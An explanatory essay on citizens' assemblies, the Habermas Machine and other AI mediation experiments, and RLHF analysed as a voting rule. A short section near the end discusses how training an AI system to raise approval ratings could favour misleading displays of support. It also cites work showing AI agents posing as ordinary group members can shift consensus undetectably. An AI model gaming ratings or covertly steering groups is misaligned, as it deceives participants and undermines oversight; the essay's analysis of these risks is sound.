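Most mini-publics have between about 20 and several hundred members. Organisers select them at random so that the group roughly mirrors the population. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the evidence in small moderated groups, and vote on recommendations, which are almost always advisory.

Ireland has used mini-publics for some of its most divisive questions. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 had 99 citizens and no politicians, and a Supreme Court judge chaired it. It spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, which gave constitutional protection to the right to life of the unborn.

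The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published a record of the last weekend. Members had already suggested what the ballots should cover. They now discussed each draft with a facilitator at every table, reworded two of the drafts and voted in secret. The questions on each ballot depended on the result of the one before:

- By 79 votes to 12, members decided against keeping the article in full.
- By 50 to 39, they chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it.
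- By 51 to 38, they recommended a new article that let parliament legislate on abortion.
- 64% recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% wanted 22 weeks and 8% wanted no time limit.

The assembly decided by majority vote after discussion, and its record doesn't show how the outvoted members felt about the result. Outside the assembly, the Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" and wanted a parliamentary committee to investigate it, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*.

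### What voters did with the advice

Only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the legalisation of abortion in 2018, and Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, credit mini-publics with preparing the way for both. Other recommendations, such as fixed terms for parliament, were not adopted.

In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that followed a citizens' assembly on gender equality. One would have widened the constitution's definition of the family, and the other, on care, would have replaced its reference to a mother's "duties in the home". Every party in parliament except one supported them, according to International IDEA's *Irish voters reject constitutional changes* (2024). But 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment, the largest No vote in any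 Irish referendum up to then (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*).

Voters never voted directly on the assembly's advice, so these defeats don't show that they rejected it. JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) reports that the government's phrase "durable relationships" departed from the recommendations of the parliamentary committee that had considered the assembly's report. Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, says in its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) that 38% of No voters in the family referendum gave the phrase's poor definition as their main reason.

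Many voters also didn't know there had been an assembly, so it couldn't have reassured them. Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) questioned 3,557 people as they left polling stations, and just under half correctly said that a citizens' assembly had discussed gender equality. People who voted No were probably more likely to refuse an interview, so the figure for all voters could differ.

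### Single-peaked preferences

If members still disagree after five weekends, it matters whether their disagreement has a pattern that majority voting can handle. The options in the assembly's fourth ballot have a natural order, from allowing abortion only for specific reasons, through limits of 12 and 22 weeks, to no time limit. Preferences are single-peaked if every member has a favourite option in this order and likes the others less the farther they are from it in either direction. With single-peaked preferences, a member whose favourite is 12 weeks may rank either neighbouring option second, but a member whose favourite is allowing abortion only for specific reasons can't prefer 22 weeks to 12.

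Duncan Black's result that majority voting then produces no cycles has a short proof. Suppose an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourite options. The middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because she and everyone to her right prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any option to its right for the same reason, with the support of the middle voter and everyone to her left. If the group sets this winner aside, one of the remaining options wins by the same argument, and repeating the process ranks all the options.

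Suppose that the 36% of assembly members who did not back abortion without restriction as to reasons all wanted it allowed only for specific reasons. About 31% of all members favoured a 12-week limit, 28% favoured 22 weeks and 5% favoured no limit. Plurality voting would then have chosen specific reasons. But if preferences were single-peaked, the 12-week limit, which the middle member favoured, would have beaten specific reasons by 64% to 36% and 22 weeks by about 67% to 33%. Nobody can check this, because the assembly did not ask members to rank all the positions.

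### Does discussion put preferences in order?

Researchers did collect full rankings at Deliberative Polls, where a random sample of citizens spends a weekend in moderated groups and questions panels of experts. Unlike assembly members, participants answer a questionnaire before and after the event instead of agreeing on recommendations. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used data from nine of these polls, covering 13 issues. For each issue, they looked for the order of options under which the most participants had single-peaked rankings, and calculated the share of participants who fitted it.

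| How prominent the issue already was | Issues | Share fitting one order before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas electricity policies, tax sharing between towns around New Haven | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate: goals for electricity supply in Texas | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High: Australian republic, British monarchy, New Haven airport | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The starting levels aren't comparable, because a larger share fits by chance when there are fewer options. With three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of people always fit some order. With four, the minimum is one-third. The changes are more informative and suggest that discussion helps mainly when the public hasn't already argued about an issue.

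Discussion brought people closer to agreeing on a favourite for only four of the 13 issues. For one Texas electricity company, 69% of the participants with a clear favourite wanted new wind or solar plants before the weekend. Afterwards 51% wanted energy conservation and 29% wanted wind or solar, but the share of participants whose rankings fit a single ordering of the options had risen from 41% to 56%. List and colleagues call agreement about what the choice involves "meta-agreement". For example, people might all come to see energy policy as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness but still disagree about how much to pay for cleaner power.

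Some of the increase may have come from participants settling on a favourite. Before the same weekend, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite, compared with 224 afterwards. By the usual definition, someone whose top options are tied does not have single-peaked preferences. Among participants with a single favourite, the share fitting one order fell from 63% to 58%. Across all 13 issues, counting only participants with a single favourite cuts the average gain from ten percentage points to about five. Forming a preference is a benefit of discussion, but it isn't the same as coming to see an issue in the same terms as others.

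The best evidence that the discussion itself had an effect comes from New Haven, where the organisers had half of the participants discuss the airport first and the other half discuss tax sharing first. Each half's rankings on tax sharing became more orderly around the time it discussed that topic. The share of rankings that fit a single ordering of the options rose from 52% to 80%, and the rise was about as large among people with a single favourite.

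Participants who answered more factual questions correctly at the end moved an average of 15 points towards a common order, compared with 5 points for the rest. On the prominent issues, the less knowledgeable half moved away from a common order. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning instead of copying politicians they liked. However, the knowledgeable participants may have differed from the others in education or interest from the start.

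A shared order also has a drawback. Someone who judges power stations by the jobs they bring may rank them in a way that fits no trade-off between cost and cleanliness. Her ranking counts as disorder by this measure, although she may understand the issue well.

None of this measures whether the outvoted members accept the result. Germann and colleagues cite studies in which participants in such events felt that others had taken their views seriously, and trusted politics more afterwards. But discussion before a vote did not make the vote seem fairer in the Swedish classes. When preferences are single-peaked, an option in the middle beats all the others, and both sides may find that option easier to accept.

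### An experiment in which everyone lost

People outside an assembly don't take part in its discussions or votes. To test their reactions, Germann and colleagues surveyed 1,309 Irish adults online in December 2020 and January 2021. The researchers described a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, replacing most welfare benefits and funded by higher taxes, and asked whether people supported it. Each person then read that the final decision had gone against their wishes.

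The researchers randomly varied two parts of the story. One was whether parliament or a referendum had made the final decision. The other was the role of a citizens' assembly, with three versions:

- There was no assembly.
- An assembly had recommended what the respondent wanted, and the final decision overturned its advice.
- An assembly had recommended the opposite of what the respondent wanted, and the final decision followed its advice.

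Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, using questions adapted from the Swedish experiments. The regression estimates imply these averages on scales from 0 to 10:

| | Fairness: parliament | Fairness: referendum | Acceptance: parliament | Acceptance: referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.70 | 6.30 | 5.52 | 6.79 |
| Assembly overturned | 5.01 | 6.88 | 5.58 | 7.00 |
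| Assembly followed | 5.94 | 6.94 | 6.32 | 7.12 |

On average across both ways of making the final decision, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58 when its advice was followed. When its advice was overturned, it still raised fairness by 0.45, but its effect on acceptance was 0.14 and not statistically significant. A referendum raised fairness by 1.49 and acceptance by 1.17. Getting the preferred outcome typically raised acceptance by the equivalent of 3.4 points in the Swedish experiments, about six times the effect of an assembly whose advice was followed.

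The two assembly stories differ in more than whether the decision followed the assembly's advice. When it did, respondents also learned that a group of ordinary citizens had studied the question and disagreed with them. As in the EU survey on majority support, they may have taken this as a sign that the decision was sound. It didn't seem to change their minds about the policy, since respondents were equally likely to change their minds in all six versions.

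Germann and colleagues expected people to mind more if politicians overturned an assembly's advice than if voters did. They rejected this idea because, compared with having no assembly, an overturned assembly had much the same effect in both cases. Comparing assemblies whose advice was followed with those that were overturned gives a different impression. When parliament decided, fairness ratings were 0.93 points higher if it followed the advice than if it overturned it. When voters decided, the difference was only 0.06 points. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this contrast is probably not due to chance for fairness, though it could be for acceptance. The researchers did not report this test, so the result is only a hint that people may not mind voters rejecting an assembly's advice.

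The assembly affected ratings only among people who distrusted politicians. People who trusted politicians gave similar ratings with or without an assembly, even when the decision followed its advice. This is good news for governments that want to win over disaffected people, although the comparison is less certain than the main result because it relies on smaller groups. How strongly people felt about the policy made no clear difference.

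The experiment probably measured first impressions more than lasting acceptance, and no respondent faced a tax bill. Only about 40% of respondents could correctly recall the whole process and its outcome, though restricting the analysis to them gave similar results. The sample underrepresented people with little education or interest in politics, and 71% supported the payment, compared with 55% in an earlier representative survey.

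Ignoring a mini-public's advice may do more damage than the Irish results suggest. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere report a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was lower when the government did not adopt the mini-public's recommendations than when there was no mini-public. The results may differ because the Belgian experiment measured support for the political system, while the Irish one measured the perceived fairness of a single decision. Neither experiment tested repeated disappointment, which Robert Folger's work on voice suggests would be worse. This is a realistic concern because the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and altered or weakened another 37%.

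### People like me

People may trust a citizens' assembly that they did not choose and could not join because they see its members as people like themselves. Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020), in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, tested this in Northern Ireland, where unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom and nationalists want to join the Republic of Ireland. In March 2019, 49 citizens spent a day in Belfast discussing the region's constitutional future. The researchers described the event to 1,018 other people and asked how similar the members were to themselves in background and experience.

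Respondents gave the members an average of 6.1 out of 10 for similarity and gave politicians 2.5. Each extra point for the members was associated with 0.65 points more support for citizens' assemblies in general and 0.57 points more willingness to accept this one's outcome, which favoured staying in the United Kingdom. Respondents' own views on staying did not significantly affect their acceptance. That is surprising after the Swedish results, but accepting the outcome required no concession from nationalists because the event decided nothing.

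The survey can't show that similarity causes trust. People who already liked the idea of an assembly may have been more likely to see its members as similar to themselves. Respondents also knew the members only from a short description.

Unionists and nationalists also wanted each other included. Unionists rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated including unionists at 7.9. Including politicians scored only 4.3. Pow and colleagues conclude that having ordinary citizens as members matters most.

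### Who authorised the assembly?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that outsiders have no good reason to defer to a mini-public, however much they trust it. As Pow and colleagues summarise her argument, democracy requires that citizens can see the laws as their own. Voters can choose and remove politicians, but not people selected by lot.

Supporters reply that a random sample will decide as everyone else would have done. Lafont answers that members stop being a representative sample once they have learned about the issue, because after a few weekends with experts their opinions may differ from those of the public they are supposed to mirror. In that case, outsiders who just adopt the members' conclusions show "blind deference". The Irish abortion assembly gives this some support. The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians' hands* described its proposals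 as surprisingly liberal and parliament as unlikely to go as far.

Pow and colleagues answer that outsiders have a form of control, because they decide for themselves whether they feel represented. This isn't convincing. Lafont's objection is about normative legitimacy, while feeling represented is a matter of perceived legitimacy, and a person can feel represented by someone who has no right to decide for her.

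A better reply is that the assembly can study a question and publish its reasons, then leave the decision to a public vote. Lafont objects to mini-publics that make decisions for the public, but she accepts that they can usefully inform wider debate. The Irish experiment also supports this arrangement, since fairness and acceptance were highest when a referendum followed the assembly's advice. Lafont's objection also applies to public panels on how AI models should behave, which are usually not followed by a referendum that would address it.

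However, a referendum authorises only the text on the ballot paper. In 2024, Irish voters could accept or reject the government's wording, but they could not choose what the assembly or the parliamentary committee had proposed. Politicians still decide what happens to recommendations that never reach a referendum, like the one for fixed-term parliaments.

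## AI systems that mediate a group's discussion

The Irish assembly on abortion took five weekends and needed a facilitator at every table. Researchers have begun testing whether AI models can do some of this work faster and for more people. In the best-known test, small groups preferred an AI system's statements of common ground to a human mediator's, and the members' views moved slightly closer together. In a later experiment, people whose side had lost trusted the process more after seeing the experiences of others with different views, although the researchers had arranged every result in advance.

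### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to find wording that a divided group would endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach agreement by giving reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it:

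1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's written opinion to predict how she would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a ranked voting rule, the Schulze method, and keeps the winning draft.
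5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members then rank these themselves, and the same rule selects one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the selected statement. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, which the members rank again.
7. Each member says whether she prefers the original statement or the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to one another because the system communicates with each of them separately, as some mediators do.

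The Schulze method compares options two at a time and selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the number of votes in its smallest majority. In the nine-member committee's cycle, A beat B with seven votes and B beat C with six, so the chain from A through B to C has a strength of six. C beat A directly with only five, so A ranks above C and wins.

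The Schulze method also works well when many drafts are nearly identical, which can easily happen when a language model writes them. If ten of the 16 drafts said almost the same thing, plurality voting would split their support and might elect an unpopular draft instead. Under the Schulze method, similar drafts don't take votes from one another.

Members vote only after the simulated election has removed most of the drafts. If the reward model mispredicts a member's preferences, she may never see the draft she would have liked best. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the groups' endorsement of its statements. They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who express themselves poorly or don't write in standard English,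 and suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

### Comparison with human mediators

The 2024 study had 5,734 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, including those whose answers trained the system. The researchers collected the data in 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022.

An experiment with 439 participants in 75 groups compared the system with human mediators. One randomly chosen member of each group served as the mediator, received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. They also rated the system's statements higher for quality and agreed with them more strongly.

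The system's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, compared with 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than a professional. The comparison also left out the critiques, which might have helped either the system or the mediators.

The evidence on fairness is weaker than the article's summary suggests. According to the summary, outside judges rated the system's statements higher for "perceived fairness". In the detailed results, 155 judges rated these statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But there was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

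The critiques seem to have been useful. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They may have preferred it only because they had put work into the revision, so in another experiment members wrote critiques but some of the new statements didn't use them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

### Statements moved one way and members the other

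In the three main sets of groups studied by Tessler and colleagues, agreement within a group rose by about eight points on average after members had used the system. They measured agreement as the percentage of the group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a five-person group scores 20 points if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. One person joining the majority therefore adds 40 points, and the average rise is equivalent to this happening in one of every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

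Agreement didn't rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. This suggests the mediation did more than expose people to other views. But these groups didn't hold a discussion either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system works better than ordinary conversation. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be private mediation in general rather than anything particular to AI.

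To estimate each side's weight in the statements, the researchers converted the texts into numbers and placed them on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. A weight of 0.36 puts a statement 36% of the way from the majority's average position to the minority's.

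The members themselves, however, moved slightly toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Some members of the minority may have found it easier to join the other side once the statement took account of their concerns, or they may have given way after seeing they were outnumbered. The usual worry that consensus leaves no record of who agreed reluctantly applies less here, because members rated their positions privately before and after.

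The weight of 0.36 measures where a statement lies between two positions, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. A vague statement could be close to the minority's position without mentioning anything its members wrote.

### What members were endorsing

Participants said whether they personally agreed with a statement. Their answers don't measure whether people accept a group decision, because the groups didn't make any. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair discussion without sharing all of those views. For example, everyone might endorse a statement that most of the group would keep the voting age at 18 but some would lower it if schools taught more politics. The group would still have to decide whether to lower it, and some members wouldn't get the outcome they wanted.

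Members' own accounts fit this. In about 60% of cases they said their view had not changed, but in two-thirds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The system may partly have helped people express their existing views better.

Most participants came from an online research platform, but the researchers also recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for a virtual citizens' assembly. In three one-hour sessions, small groups considered the same nine questions without hearing from experts. Opinions shifted in a common direction on five questions, though the evidence was strong for only two. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, while views on Brexit did not change.

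Separate groups could have shifted in the same direction because one side had better arguments or because the system favoured that side. The researchers found no significant link between statements leaning towards a proposal and members moving towards it. This is reassuring, but a bias too small for the test to detect could matter if millions of people used the same system.

### Later studies and criticism

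The experiments used groups of up to five people, but the system's main attraction is that it might serve thousands. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Members could inspect the statements at each stage, which would be easier than checking whether one statement fairly represents 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues also warn that seeking the widest endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements.

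Scale could also disadvantage people with minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought most people disagreed with them. Every language model tested wrote summaries that represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The study did not test the Habermas Machine, whose critique stage might correct some of this, but only if members read the draft and write critiques pointing out missing arguments.

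A minority may not be satisfied even when an AI system represents its views well. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of helping junior members who disagreed with senior ones. When an AI system posted counterarguments of its own, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also paraphrased the juniors' private messages and posted them, the juniors wrote more but felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. Seniors often discounted messages from the AI system, and juniors felt that the reworded arguments were no longer theirs. The Habermas Machine also rewords what people write, but its groups had no senior members.

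Some people may reject AI mediation before trying it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of how information about AI-enabled deliberation affects participation, and concludes that certain groups may be considerably less willing to accept this kind of deliberation. The participants in the DeepMind study knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they had signed up to take part in research.

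Several critics accept the measurements but object to the idea of deliberation behind them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine CACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the system gives people a secondary role. This objection has some merit, because members of a real assembly question one another and can change the topic, whereas the system's users can only submit text and rank what comes back. Tessler and colleagues concede in the 2026 essay that people who never meet may not build trust, and that a policy they all support on paper could fail without it.

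According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe questions whether consensus is the right goal, arguing that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce it. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about a German newspaper report, says Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for publicity. His complaint about the name is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the system's statements help a group.

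Other researchers are trying to reduce the work of deliberating. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, participants must read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time but remove the experience of taking part, which had made Swedish students and Indonesian villagers view a decision more favorably.

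### An experiment in which everyone's side lost

A group that finds common ground may still have to make a decision that some members oppose. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could improve losers' consent. They recruited 181 American adults online and asked them to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritising domestic applicants over foreign ones.

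The experiment had two parts that a participant might or might not receive, which made four groups:

| | Saw the display | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Had an AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Had no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

In the interview, an AI system with a synthetic voice spent about 45 minutes asking people about their lives, their work and the three topics. One question was whether immigration policy had ever affected them or someone close to them. A language model then used each transcript to predict how strongly the person would support each proposal. In 82% of cases, its predictions matched the side the person had taken beforehand.

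After the vote on each proposal, the display showed the interviewees as small figures, arranged from left to right by their predicted support. Participants had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support, and could then explore others. Each profile contained a short biography, excerpts from the interview and recordings of the person's voice. On average, participants opened about four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

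Every participant then saw a page announcing whether the proposal had passed, and the result always went against their own view. Participants who had not seen the display saw little more than the result and a brief statement that it reflected the majority.

### What the display and the interview changed

Fulay and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, which measure a difference against the usual spread of people's answers. Adding their published estimates together gives the following differences from people who had neither the interview nor the display:

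| Rating | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The display's effects on trust and understanding are large and statistically clear. Its effect on willingness to comply is less certain (p = 0.06, 90% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The compliance scale combined five questions, none of which showed a significant effect on its own after correction for multiple testing. The effect was smallest (0.14 points on a seven-point scale) on the question closest to losers' consent, whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with. As in the Swedish classes, people's opinion of the process improved more than their willingness to comply with the result.

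The display also made participants feel more connected to the other people (0.82) and respect them more (0.58). It did not make participants more willing to interact with them, and it did not measurably change participants' support for the proposals.

Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). The interaction of −0.53 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it could be due to chance because the researchers tested many outcomes and did not correct the main results for this. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees were more invested in the process and reacted more strongly when it went against them, which would resemble Folger's frustration effect. Some interviewees also wondered whether anyone had looked at their profile.

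The interview's clearest benefit was that people felt heard, which fits the older experiments on voice and suggests that a human listener may not be essential. However, the three questions on feeling heard measured slightly different things. The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by two points out of seven, but had no significant effect on whether people thought their input was valuable. People can apparently feel heard by a machine and still doubt that it made any difference.

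The evidence is also weaker for the interview than for the display. Interviewed participants had agreed to return a week later, and most of the comparison group were new recruits, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers controlled for age, income, politics and initial opinions, but people willing to come back may be more patient with such exercises. The same problem also affects the interaction on trust.

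The experiment also compared the display with a weak alternative. One participant who had neither the interview nor the display said of the process, "this is some bull". A plain table of votes and a paragraph of reasons might have achieved much of the same gain, and several participants asked for that. The experiment can't separate the effects of the voices, the biographies and the picture of where everyone stood.

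### Trust in a result arranged in advance

Fulay and colleagues wanted to study people who lose a vote, so they arranged for every participant to lose. They chose which profiles to show each participant based on how that participant had voted. The profiles contained real people's words and voices, but the selection gave a false picture of the group. Participants who wanted a $30 minimum wage saw people whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, and were told that the proposal had failed. Those who opposed it saw people whose predicted support averaged 63, and were told that it had passed.

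The researchers also considered changing the predicted support shown on individual profiles, but decided against it because participants might notice that someone's words did not match their score, which would reduce trust. They selected real people instead, so every profile a participant checked would be accurate.

This is a legitimate experimental design, and the article explains it openly, but it means that a participant's vote only ever produced the opposite result. The display nevertheless raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points out of seven. It had about the same effect on people's belief that they understood how participants' opinions and experiences had informed the decisions, although those opinions had not decided anything.

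The follow-up interviews show how this happened. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording among the profiles reassured them. Another, who had seen the display but had not been interviewed, said "my vote counted just as much as everyone else". A third, who had not seen the display, called the process a rigged black box, which was the closest of the three views to the truth.

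Perceived legitimacy therefore rose without any improvement in how the decision was made. Hearing opponents explain themselves is arguably part of a fair process, and the display did give participants this. That justifies their higher ratings of respect and connection, but not their greater trust in the votes.

The experiment had no group whose votes were counted honestly, so it can't show whether people would have trusted an honest process more. People react to unfairness when they can see it, as the Swedish students did to the rigged vote. The participants in the American study had no way to see that the results were fixed, and in a single session they had no chance to compare them with someone who had been told the opposite.

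### If ratings become the target

An organisation that wants its decisions accepted might test several versions of a tool like this and keep the one with the highest ratings. Suppose one version selects profiles at random and shows 52% support for a decision, while another selects more supporters and shows 65%. In the EU survey, people considered a decision more legitimate when they learned that a majority supported it, so the second version may well get better ratings. The organisation would then adopt a misleading display without anyone intending to deceive.

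The risk grows with the number of versions tested, and automated systems can test many. Training an AI system to raise the ratings does not favour an honest count over a convincing display unless something other than the ratings penalises the display. The Habermas Machine has a milder form of the same problem because it selects the statements that it predicts people will endorse, and a statement that leaves out the hard part of a question could have high predicted endorsement.

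Organisations could still use the ratings if they first checked what affects them. Researchers could repeat the American experiment with four groups, giving each an honest or an arranged result, with or without the display. If people rated arranged and honest results the same, high ratings would not be evidence that a process was honest. The ratings might still show whether people felt heard, which seems to matter to them in its own right. Low ratings would still be a reason to look for a fault.

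The honesty of a process has to be checked in other ways. An outside auditor could recount the original votes and confirm how the system chose which profiles to show. Participants in the American study wanted to see the vote totals and to compare the AI system's summaries with the transcripts. Such checks work best when there are votes to recount. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents participating as ordinary members can shift a group's consensus, and warns that the result may look the same from outside as a consensus people reached by themselves. To check such a group, an auditor would need to know which members were AI agents and what they had said.

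## Training an AI model on many people's preferences as a form of voting

The Habermas Machine used a simulated election to choose each group's statement. Developers also combine many people's preferences when they train a chatbot, but the usual method assumes that everyone has the same tastes. This method ranks possible answers in the same order as the Borda count under ideal conditions, but under more realistic ones it can score an answer above one that everyone prefers. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, but they don't seem to have tested whether the people affected would accept any of them more readily.

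### Where the disagreement disappears

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. People working as annotators see the answers in pairs and choose the one they prefer.
3. The developer pools these choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single score.
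4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Information about who disagreed is lost in the third step, because the reward model is trained on which answer won each comparison but not on who chose it. If five annotators prefer one answer and four prefer another, the data look the same as if one indecisive annotator had made the choice nine times. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that RLHF treats conflicting preferences as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is reasonable when annotators are checking a sum, but not when they disagree about how frankly a chatbot should discuss euthanasia.

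Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is:

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

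### The Borda count inside RLHF

Suppose the nine committee members are the annotators, and A, B and C are three possible answers to a prompt. As before, four members rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. If every member compares every pair, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
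| A | – | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0.44 |
| B | 5/9 | – | 6/9 | 0.61 |
| C | 5/9 | 3/9 | – | 0.44 |

An answer earns one Borda point each time a member prefers it to a rival, and it wins a comparison in the same way. The averages are therefore the Borda totals of 8, 11 and 8 divided by 18, the highest possible total, so they rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

The scores that best fit these choices are 0 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C. Under the formula, these scores give B a 61% chance of beating each rival. B actually beats A 56% of the time and C 67% of the time, so the scores match B's average win rate but not the individual comparisons. They also tie A and C, although five of the nine members prefer C to A.

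*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that RLHF ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, whatever the annotators' preferences are. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its real one. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the order of the scores must match the order of the real averages. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 article by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

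The result requires that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that the developer have unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model be able to give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives other answers. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, if at all.

The fourth step of RLHF can turn a small lead in score into a model that almost always gives the leading answer. If the language model originally gives A, B and C equally often, mild optimisation under the standard training objective raises B's share to 44%, and optimisation ten times as strong raises it to 98%. On this committee, B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. But Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

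Many developers instead train only on the annotators' majority choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. C would then rank above A, but a five-to-four majority would count as much as a unanimous vote.

### Paraphrases, strong feelings and mixed instructions

Even if nobody changes their mind, the winner can depend on which answers the annotators compare. In the version of the committee whose majorities form a cycle, A beats B by seven to two, B beats C by six to three and C beats A by five to four. Suppose the language model writes two paraphrases of C, and annotators split evenly when they compare one version of C with another. The average win rates change as follows:

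| Answer | One version of each answer | Three versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.47 |

B replaces A as the winner because B does well against C and is now compared with C three times. RLHF lacks the protection against near-identical texts that the Schulze method gives the Habermas Machine. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours. For example, a polite refusal and a curt one might or might not count.

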